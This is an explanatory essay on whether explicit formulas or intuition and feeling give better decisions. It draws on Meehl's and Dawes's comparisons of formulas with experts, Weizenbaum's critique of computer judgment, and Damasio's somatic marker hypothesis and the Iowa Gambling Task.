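# Can people be trusted to reason from explicit values when formal systems replace intuition?

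## What is left for people to do when a formula replaces intuition?

A manager decides by feel when she hires the candidate she warmed to in the interview, and by rule when she scores every candidate on the same five questions and hires the one with the highest total. Lenders score applicants and transplant services rank patients in much the same way, and computers have made such rules easy to apply. People still have work to do when a rule is used, and how well they do it is an open question.

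*Affect* is the felt sense that something is good or bad, from a faint pull to a strong emotion. *Intuition* is a judgement that arrives without steps the person can report. The two often occur together, but a radiologist may see at a glance that a scan is abnormal and feel little about it. A *formal procedure* is a fixed set of steps that turns stated inputs into a decision, so that anyone applying it gets the same result. A points table for housing applicants is an example. An *optimised system* is a formal procedure that someone has chosen or tuned to score as high as possible on a stated objective. An example is a program that tries thousands of points tables and keeps the one that best identifies tenants who pay their rent, with rent paid as the objective. *Explicit values* are what a person or organisation says it cares about, in terms precise enough to reason from or compute with.

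### Three jobs in one small decision

Any decision involves three jobs. Someone has to predict the results of each option. Someone has to value those results by saying how good or bad each would be and how much one counts against another. And someone should check the answer before acting on it.

In the usual textbook method for making a decision, only the last of six steps is calculation. Thagard (2001), in *How to Make Decisions*, takes the steps from the management scholar Max Bazerman: define the problem, identify the criteria, weight them, list the alternatives, rate each alternative on each criterion, then multiply the ratings by the weights and add up. The method has no step for checking the answer.

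Suppose an accountant has job offers from a bank and a charity. She cares about pay, interesting work and free time, gives them weights of 5, 3 and 2, and rates both jobs out of 10 on each.

| | Weight | Bank rating | Charity rating | Bank points | Charity points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5 | 9 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| Interest | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| Free time | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | | | | 66 | 63 |

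The bank wins by three points. The formula did the multiplying and adding, but she supplied every number. Her weights are plainly values, while her ratings combine values with predictions. She can safely predict that the bank will pay 70,000 a year and the charity 48,000, but to rate those salaries 9 and 5 she has to judge how much good the extra 22,000 would do her. To rate free time, she likewise has to guess the hours and then decide how much she minds a late evening.

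If she moves one point of weight from pay to interest, the weights become 4, 4 and 2. The bank's score then drops to 62 and the charity's rises to 66, even though neither job has changed.

Prediction is the easier job to hand over to a formula, because past cases can show whether a forecast was right, and statistical formulas often forecast at least as well as experienced people. But past cases can't show that pay deserves a weight of 5. People still have to make that kind of judgement when a computer optimises the weights. A recruitment agency could have a computer choose the weights so that the people it placed stayed in their jobs as long as possible, but someone would first have to decide that staying is what matters, and that decision would determine all the weights.

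People can still check the formula's answer against their own reaction to it. Thagard taught a first-year course on critical thinking, and many of his students disliked the weighted sum and trusted their gut feelings more. He grants that the method helps people avoid forgetting an option or a goal, and that it lays out the reasoning so others can examine it, which they can't do with a gut feeling. But he also describes a student who works through the numbers, finds that philosophy scores higher than computer science, and reacts with "I don't want to do that!" Thagard argues that this reaction need not be foolish, since the weights may not reflect what the student cares about. He once knew a woman who made decisions by flipping a coin, noticing how she felt when it came up heads, and using that feeling rather than the coin to help her choose.

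Feelings can also mislead the person doing the check. Thagard's examples include cravings that override every other desire and prejudice against job candidates of a particular sex or race. If the accountant is dismayed by the bank's 66 points, she may have put too much weight on pay, or she may just be nervous about starting somewhere bigger. Thagard concedes that it is hard to tell by introspection whether an intuition rests on reliable and relevant information.

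### From Franklin's columns to Weizenbaum's objection

The weighted sum has a well-known ancestor in Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important decision. Franklin replied that he didn't know enough to say what Priestley should decide, but could tell him how to decide. He thought hard cases were hard mainly because people never have all the reasons for and against in mind at once, so their inclination changes as different reasons occur to them. His remedy was to divide half a sheet of paper into two columns, list the reasons for and against over several days, and strike out reasons on opposite sides that seemed to weigh the same until he could see where the balance lay. This method addresses patchy attention more than emotion. Franklin offered no way to calculate the weights; he judged them himself and did not claim they had the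 precision of algebra.

In the 1940s and 1950s, expected-utility theory improved on Franklin's method by adding a precise way to handle risk. The theory was developed chiefly in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Both books derive the rule of maximising expected utility from a short list of axioms, which are basic rules proposed for rational choice. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the accountant has settled on the weights that favour the charity, 66 to 62, and then learns that the charity has a one-in-five chance of losing its main grant. She thinks the job would be worth only 30 points to her without the grant. The charity's expected utility is then 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 30, or 58.8, which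 puts the bank ahead again at 62. (This treats her points as a measure of how she would trade one risk against another, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.) The one-in-five is a prediction and the 30 is a value. She can use the theory to combine them, but she still has to decide what she wants.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that calculation of this kind had spread too far. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' typed sentences into questions. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, he took up the philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark that government policymakers who prided themselves on being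 rational "did not judge; they calculated".

One of Weizenbaum's weaker arguments is that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, because its decision is a determined calculation with only one possible outcome. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes him on this and argues similarly that ChatGPT's output is a computed decision and therefore not judgment in the human sense. But this excludes computers from judgment by definition, and a patient who wants the same treatment as other patients may well prefer a procedure with only one possible outcome.

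A better argument concerns the reasons behind decisions. Weizenbaum allowed that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some of them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He had warned in 1972 that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has grounds to challenge it. Checking that output requires a person who can ask for reasons and someone who has to answer.

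John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and took it to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no limit on a computer's intelligence. He thought that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours in some human affairs. The two men disagreed most sharply over psychotherapy by machine. McCarthy saw no objection if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that he feared patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, a worry that a higher cure rate would not have resolved.

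Later summaries tend to make Weizenbaum's position more absolute. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short online entry on the book, attributes to him a distinction between *deciding*, which a programmer can reduce to computation, and *choosing*, which takes judgement and can include emotion. According to the entry, he held that computers should never make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. He is more careful in the book's best-known sentence, which says that since we have no way of making computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" allows for a different answer later, although his objection to machine therapy does not seem to be limited to the present.

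### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories in psychology draw a similar contrast between judging and calculating. They divide thinking into two types, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous as System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the names Type 1 and Type 2. Type 1 processes run automatically and do not need working memory, the small mental store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processes do need it, and they let a person reason about hypothetical situations, such as what life would be like after a year at the bank. On this account, Type 1 thinking produces a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may then change.

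Evans and Stanovich reject much of the traditional picture, in which fast thinking is emotional and slow thinking is logical. *The Dual Process model* (2025), a paper on how people judge whether an act was intentional, describes the picture that way. Evans and Stanovich say that speed and bias often accompany Type 1 thinking but don't define it, and they call it a fallacy to blame every bias on Type 1 or to credit every correct answer to Type 2. Emotion is even harder to assign to one type. Evans (2008) left it out of his list of attributes, though he thought it would clearly belong in System 1. Five years later, he and Stanovich published a table of how various theorists divide the mind, with basic emotions on the intuitive side and complex emotions on the reflective side.

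Newer work adds to the doubt. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) reviewed studies of logical, moral and cooperative choices and found no solid evidence that fast thinking cannot produce certain kinds of answer. People have "logical intuitions" as well as misleading ones.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people who reflect more choose better without switching to a different way of deciding. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks, based on forecasts from four experts whose past hit rates were shown. They told one group to answer spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The reflective group's choices were closer to the answer given by probability theory, but the researchers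 found no sign that this group had switched to step-by-step rules. For most people in both groups, the best-fitting model was a network in which the options and the evidence strengthen or weaken one another until one option is strongest. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, found that among 249 people, those who more readily stop to reflect chose better, apparently by using the same process more consistently.

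So deliberation helped, but not because a logical faculty took over from an emotional one. The stock task also had a right answer and gave people all the evidence, so it tested prediction and didn't require anyone to say what they valued. Thagard had earlier proposed a network model of the same kind for choices where people do have to say what they value. In his model, the importance of a goal can change as the network settles, whereas a weighted sum keeps its weights fixed. For example, a student who at first most wants to have fun at the weekend finds that fun matters less once it conflicts with an exam. If Thagard is right, the accountant may not still agree at the end with the weights of 5, 3 and 2 that she wrote down at the start. His evidence is a computer model and some everyday examples, so this remains a conjecture.

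One claim is that explicit reasoning corrects feeling, because someone who writes down the options and the weights will catch the forgotten alternative, the passing craving or the prejudice. Franklin's columns and Bazerman's six steps both rest on this claim. If it is true, people who follow stated steps should do better than people who go by feel, at least where someone can score the results. A second claim is that feeling supplies or corrects what explicit reasoning lacks, because people need some source for the weights and a sinking heart may be the only sign that the weights are wrong. If that is true, people who cannot feel much about their options, or who set the feeling aside, should decide worse even when their reasoning is intact. Both claims could be true, in which case the accountant would need both the table and her feelings, and would still have to work out which to trust when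 they disagreed.

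## Do formulas predict better than experienced people?

Since the 1920s, researchers have tested whether people who follow explicit rules predict better than people who rely on experience. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the early tests in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that statistical rules predicted at least as well as trained professionals and often better. Many clinicians were angry and did not believe him.

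### Meehl's question

Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl kept the comparison between professionals and rules narrow. The question, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, must have only a few possible answers. The professional and the rule must have the same information about each case, and they are judged by how well they do on average across all the cases. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he never proposed to do without them.

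The comparison is between a formal procedure based on how often things happened in the past, such as an insurer's table of death rates, and a specialist's informal judgment of a case. It therefore tests intuition more than affect.

In the 1940s, psychologists still disagreed about whether past rates could be used to predict an individual's behavior. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered objections of this kind in 1952, writing that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either. Meehl ended up closer to Hill's view. If Hill is right, both sides rely on past cases, and the dispute is over who uses them better.

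### A century of comparisons

The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, including a man's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favour reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

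Burgess then compared his method with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the board. The psychiatrists classed each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. Burgess predicted success for anyone with at least ten points.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
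| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Burgess only tied with the second psychiatrist on violations, and he beat the first by just one point on successes. But neither psychiatrist matched him on both, even though they could leave out the men they were unsure about and he made a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews found similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, on subjects including throat infections, college grades and suicide attempts. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and professionals were more accurate in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) gathered 67 studies from 56 years of research.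 According to Recht, 52% of a set of 48 predictions from that review favoured statistics, 38% were roughly level and 10% favoured the clinicians. Professionals were therefore seldom much more accurate than formulas, but in a large share of these comparisons the two methods did about equally well.

In 2025 Viljoen and colleagues published a meta-analysis that directly compared unstructured judgement with tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They had registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis to suit the results. The tools predicted better, according to *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a Palo Alto University article for forensic psychologists.

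Some of these tools are guided checklists, which list what the evaluator should consider but leave the final rating to her. The Palo Alto article cites a review of 68 studies, covering 25,980 people, in which checklists predicted violence about as well as formulas did. If that is right, much of the benefit may come from making every evaluator look at the same proven factors. But *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism in Online Versus Contact Child Sexual Offending*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of more than 45,000 sexual offenders in which checklists were less accurate than formulas but more accurate than unaided judgement. The 2026 review also reports that evaluators who adjust a formula's score tend to make it less accurate.

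None of these methods predicts violence well. Palo Alto University describes another review, of 24,827 people, in which only 41% of those rated high-risk later committed a violent offence, although 91% of those rated low-risk did not. Studies by a tool's own designers report about twice the accuracy that independent researchers find.

### Why simple addition does so well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula can predict better than experienced people even when the weights it gives to each factor are poorly chosen. He compared five ways of making the same predictions. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for four tasks, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

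| What they predicted | Human judges | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

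The judges who predicted grades were graduate students, not experts, and the admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row is based on only 23 students. But the judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists, and only five of them did better than equal weights.

The second column of numbers, for copies of the judges, is the oddest. To copy a judge, researchers work out which weights best reproduce that person's past judgements and apply them to the cases. The copy uses no information that the judge lacked, yet on average it beat the judge in every row. Dawes's explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently, and the copy removes that inconsistency. An admissions tutor might give a file 7 out of 10 in the morning and 5 at the end of a long day, whereas the copy would give it the same mark both times.

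Dawes knew of one published exception. Loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time on average, against 72% for their copies. When another researcher rescaled some lopsided financial figures and ran the comparison again, 72% of the copies predicted better than the officers they were modeled on. Dawes added that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

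Equal weights do better still, which consistency does not explain. When measures are added together, the errors in one partly cancel the errors in the others. Suppose an admissions office has three measures of each applicant, all on the same scale, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with later success. If the measures are uncorrelated with one another, their sum has a correlation of 3 × 0.3 / √3, or about 0.52, with success. If they have correlations of 0.5 with one another, the figure falls to about 0.37, which is still better than any of them alone.

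Changing the weights usually makes little difference to the ranking. If one office counts the first of two unrelated measures double and another office counts the second double, their scores will still have a correlation of 0.80. That is why Dawes could draw weights at random, provided each factor counted in the right direction, and do about as well as the copies of the judges, which used the judges' own weights.

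Fitted weights should predict best when there are enough past cases, but with few cases they pick up accidents of the sample. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each factor to beat equal ones. Equal weights predicted better in the studies of first-year grades, which had 90 students and 10 factors, while fitted weights predicted much better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 factors.

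People still have to choose the factors and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and Dawes thought they were good at this. He and a colleague had written that the skill required was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted particular features and then rated how severe each case was overall. The features predicted how long the patients lived once a researcher put them into a formula, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

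His best-known example predicted marital happiness from only two variables, by subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises asking couples how happy they are before they start counting, because one woman decided to get a divorce after doing the count.

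### Did Meehl rig the contest?

Recht argues that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. His derivation begins by grouping people whose recorded information is identical. Suppose 100 prisoners have the same record on paper, and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster must give each man a probability *p* of reoffending. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between *p* and what happens, counting reoffending as 1 and staying out of trouble as 0. If she gives every man the same *p*, her average penalty is

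0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

The penalty is smallest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the group's own rate. Suppose a parole officer gives half the men a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance, but is only guessing who belongs in which half. His average forecast is also 30%, but his penalty rises to 0.25 because the distinctions he draws aren't real.

The same reasoning covers any group and any scoring rule. Suppose a share *q* of a group reoffends, and a forecast *p* receives the penalty *S*(*p*, 1) for each person who reoffends and *S*(*p*, 0) for each person who doesn't. The best forecast for the group is the value of *p* that minimizes *q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0). The overall average weights each group's penalty by its size, so choosing the best forecast for each group also minimizes the overall average. The best forecast therefore depends only on the group's rate and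 the scoring rule, not on an expert's feel for the individual. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the way the choice of measure determines which procedure is best.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that a table is unbeatable if it contains the true rates for the people being judged, and nobody has those in advance. The rates in a real table come from earlier people, who may have been too few or too different, as Recht stresses. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the old ones become less accurate, whereas medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years. An expert who knew the true rates would also tie with the unbeatable table. The derivation explains why a good table is hard to beat, but the studies by Burgess and his successors showed that real tables, many of them crude, usually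 predict at least as well as real experts.

The derivation also requires that people with the same record get the same forecast. In practice, an expert may see something that isn't in the record.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's classic example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chances of going near zero, but a table with no entry for broken legs will still give 90%.

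Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such things, but replied that someone should keep a record of how often they are right when they declare a case exceptional. Suppose the parole officer says that ten of the 100 men will reoffend, although the table gives each of them a less than even chance of doing so. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, the officer improves on the table only if more than five of the ten reoffend. Meehl wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", because a clinician's certainty counts only if his record supports it.

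This seems right wherever someone can keep such a record. But a record takes time to build, and odd cases may be too rare or too varied to provide one. A broken leg is also an unusually clear exception because everyone can see why it matters, whereas an officer who senses that a prisoner has changed has much less evidence to offer. Dawes adds that exceptions harm people who go unnoticed. A university that admits a student with a low score because of a special talent must reject a student with a higher score, whose talents might have proved just as impressive if anyone had looked.

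Formulas can also use more information than they could in 1954. As Recht points out, language models can now process detailed patient records, so a rule can use some of the details that only a clinician would once have noticed.

### When to trust experience

In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes he has kept updating, the statistician Shalizi asks why experts do poorly against simple formulas when other research suggests that people's quick rules of thumb work very well in everyday life. He gives several possible explanations and says he can't judge between them.

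Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They started from opposing views. As a young man, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even though results from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in burning buildings without comparing options. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

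One account treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. This requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is coming. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise is already in its price. Long-range political forecasters don't meet it either, and in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

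Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease.

Nobody can tell whether an intuition is good by how sure they feel about it, because an unskilled intuition can feel just as compelling. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it. They also think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at sensing fraud.

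This helps to explain Meehl's results. Many of the studies used tasks where the signs were weak and professionals learned the outcome years later, if at all. Under those conditions people miss faint patterns and apply the ones they find inconsistently, so even a formula that is often wrong can make fewer mistakes than they do. Kahneman and Klein say formulas also do much better than people in very predictable settings, such as running an airport's automatic trains, where people fail through lapses of attention.

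The evidence for expert skill is weaker than it looks, however, because researchers who study firefighters usually identify the experts by asking colleagues, and seldom compare them with a formula. Kahneman and Klein admit that an experienced clinician could do better than a novice and still do worse than a simple sum. Researchers also questioned the nurses about particular cases, identified the signs they had been using, some of them new to medicine, and built a course for new nurses around those signs. This fits Dawes's view that people excel at knowing what to look for, but leaves open whether a person or a formula should combine the signs.

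Formulas also don't suit every task. Kahneman and Klein say their builders need the right variables, an outcome they can measure, plenty of similar cases, enough at stake to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon change. They also want people to keep supervising the formula, though they and Recht warn that people who rely on such rules can become less alert or less skilled.

### Accurate forecasts and the choice of outcomes

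About half of the men Burgess's method marked as likely violators did not violate parole. Whether a board should keep such men in prison depends on how bad it thinks each kind of mistake is. If a board thinks releasing a man who reoffends is three times as bad as holding a man who wouldn't have, it should hold anyone whose risk is above 25%, because above that point three times the chance of reoffending exceeds the chance of not reoffending. A board that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should set its threshold at 50%. The first board would hold a man with a 30% risk and the second would release him, although both have the same accurate forecast.

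The forecast also may not show how a longer or shorter sentence would change a person's risk of reoffending, which a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know. Shalizi credits the legal scholar Sonja Starr with distinguishing this effect from the person's risk under current conditions. He still sees one advantage in formulas, even if they prove no fairer than judges. Because they are explicit and public, citizens can argue about them and improve them.

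Dawes found that weights hardly matter when the factors tend to rise together or are unrelated. But for the accountant choosing between a bank and a charity, the factors conflicted, since the job with better pay was duller and had longer hours. In such cases a small change in the weights can change which option scores highest, as it did for her, so Dawes's finding does not make it any easier to choose values.

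Dawes describes a public decision of this sort, made in Denver in 1974. The police wanted a new handgun bullet that would be more likely to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, separately asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and the ballistics experts how well each bullet achieved it. The policymakers wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from shooting back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. They couldn't agree on how much each goal should count, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

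The experts' ratings were predictions that someone could test on a firing range. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders turned out to be almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three ratings equally gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight and stopping power one-third. The council could not have used a ballistics test to determine whether that balance was right.

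## Can people decide well without feeling?

Brain damage occasionally leaves people able to reason but unable to feel much, and their lives afterwards help answer this question. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes one such patient, whom he calls Elliot.

### A man who knew but did not feel

Elliot had a successful career until a benign tumour began pressing on his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed the tumour and the brain tissue it had destroyed. Most of the damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

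Afterwards he could talk, calculate and remember as well as before. But he needed prompting to get ready for work, and there he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him. He ignored his friends' warnings about a disreputable business partner and lost all his savings, and he divorced twice.

Tests did not reveal the hidden fault Damasio expected to find in Elliot's intellect. His IQ was in the superior range. He also did well on a card-sorting test that people with frontal damage often fail, in which the rule changes without warning. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave him social problems to solve. Asked how someone who had broken a spouse's flowerpot could keep the peace, Elliot thought of as many sensible answers as healthy people did. He was better than they were at considering consequences, as in a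 story about a bank teller who hands over too much money. After listing plenty of workable options in one session, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Elliot's feelings had changed. He described the collapse of his life so calmly that Damasio thought hearing the story pained him more than telling it pained Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did. Damasio's group studied 12 patients with similar damage and found that all of them made poor decisions and had flattened emotions.

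This doesn't prove that the loss of feeling caused the bad decisions, because one injury could have damaged two separate abilities. Damasio also points out that most of Saver's tests asked Elliot only to think of options or consequences, not to choose between them. The problems also didn't change in response to his answers, as a business deal would. His reasoning may have been less intact than his scores suggest.

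Damasio had two ideas about what had gone wrong. Without feeling, Elliot may have been unable to give his options different values, which left his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". Or he may have been unable to keep the options in mind for long enough to choose. Feeling could in fact help a healthy person in at least three ways:

- **Directing attention.** The accountant with two job offers feels a twinge at the thought of the bank's long hours, so she asks about them again.
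- **Summarising experience.** A few dull summers in offices have left her with a dislike of banks that she would struggle to itemise.
- **Caring about an outcome.** Feeling may be part of what it is to care. It is hard to see in what sense she would mind being bored if boredom never felt bad.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explains cases like Elliot's with the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a signal, related to the state of the body, that marks a possible outcome as good or bad. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) describes how he thinks these signals work.

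Suppose the accountant once worked for a bully, and her stomach tightened every morning. On Damasio's account, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of job and that bodily state. When she imagines working for a similar manager, the link brings the state back. Her stomach may tighten again, or the brain areas that register the body may behave as if it had, a shortcut that Damasio calls the "as if" loop. She may notice this as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.

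The markers quickly rule out some options and favour others, and she then decides among the few that remain by reasoning about costs and benefits. Damasio thinks the markers also strengthen attention and working memory. Without them, the options seem about equally good, and the person must work through every pairing of option and outcome by logic alone, which is slow and may leave out what the person has learned from experience. The hypothesis therefore mainly explains how people direct attention and summarise experience. It explains less about caring, because it assumes that some bodily states feel good and others feel bad.

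### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game in 1994 to measure what was wrong with these patients. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. A player receives $2,000 in play money and tries to win as much as possible by taking cards from four decks. Every card brings a win, but some also bring a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this. The losses below are for the first ten cards of each deck, as listed in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

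| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In the Iowa experiments, healthy players at first favoured decks A and B but gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Both groups reacted after they won or lost money, but healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients did not.

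In 1997 the group repeated the game and interrupted it at intervals to ask players what they knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and understood them by around card 80. Bechara and colleagues report that these players had begun to sweat ahead of risky choices and to prefer the good decks before they had even a hunch. Several patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. The researchers concluded that knowing which decks are good is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing well. On this reading, the healthy players' feelings reflected what they had learned from the game before they could put it into words.

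### What the players knew

Players may have known more than they told the Iowa researchers, who had asked only broad questions, such as what players knew about what was going on in the game. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) asked 20 students those same questions during the game and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group had to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one deck they would stick with, first after 20 cards and then after every ten more.

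Every time the researchers asked, most of these students could identify one of the two decks that had paid best so far. Nearly all who were choosing well could also give figures that justified their choice. Overall, the students identified the best decks more reliably than they chose from them. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

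Bechara and colleagues replied that players in their study had started to sweat before choosing from the bad decks when they had only minimal knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that by card 50 at least 80% of their own students knew the $50 decks were the good ones, and that the 1997 study found no significant difference in sweating before that point.

It is also unclear what the sweating means. In the original game, the payoffs from the bad decks varied more. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the payoffs from the good decks varied more. Players sweated more before taking cards from the good decks, even though they clearly preferred those decks. The Iowa group suggested that sweating reflected a positive marker in this version. But if sweating can accompany both good and bad prospects, a player would need some other signal to know whether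 to take the card.

This leaves little evidence that feeling guided players before they knew anything. But the students had normal feelings as well as knowledge, so it doesn't show that feeling was unnecessary. Maia and McClelland accept that they have not ruled out unconscious influences. Bechara and colleagues say their hypothesis never required markers to be unconscious, and they put more weight on the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

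### Missing feelings or failure to relearn

Those patients may instead have been unable to change their minds about the decks. Deck B pays $100 a card with no losses until the ninth card. By then a player who has stayed with it is $800 up, compared with $400 for someone who has stayed with D. Players first learn that the $100 decks look good, and to do well they must then change their minds. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients can't do this, and cite an experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues in which people with damage low in the frontal lobes won points by touching one pattern and leaving another alone. When the researchers swapped the patterns, these patients could say that the rule had changed, but they kept responding in the old way.

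Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then reordered the cards in the Iowa game so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players. This is the most damaging result for the somatic marker hypothesis, because people without markers should have struggled with the reordered decks too.

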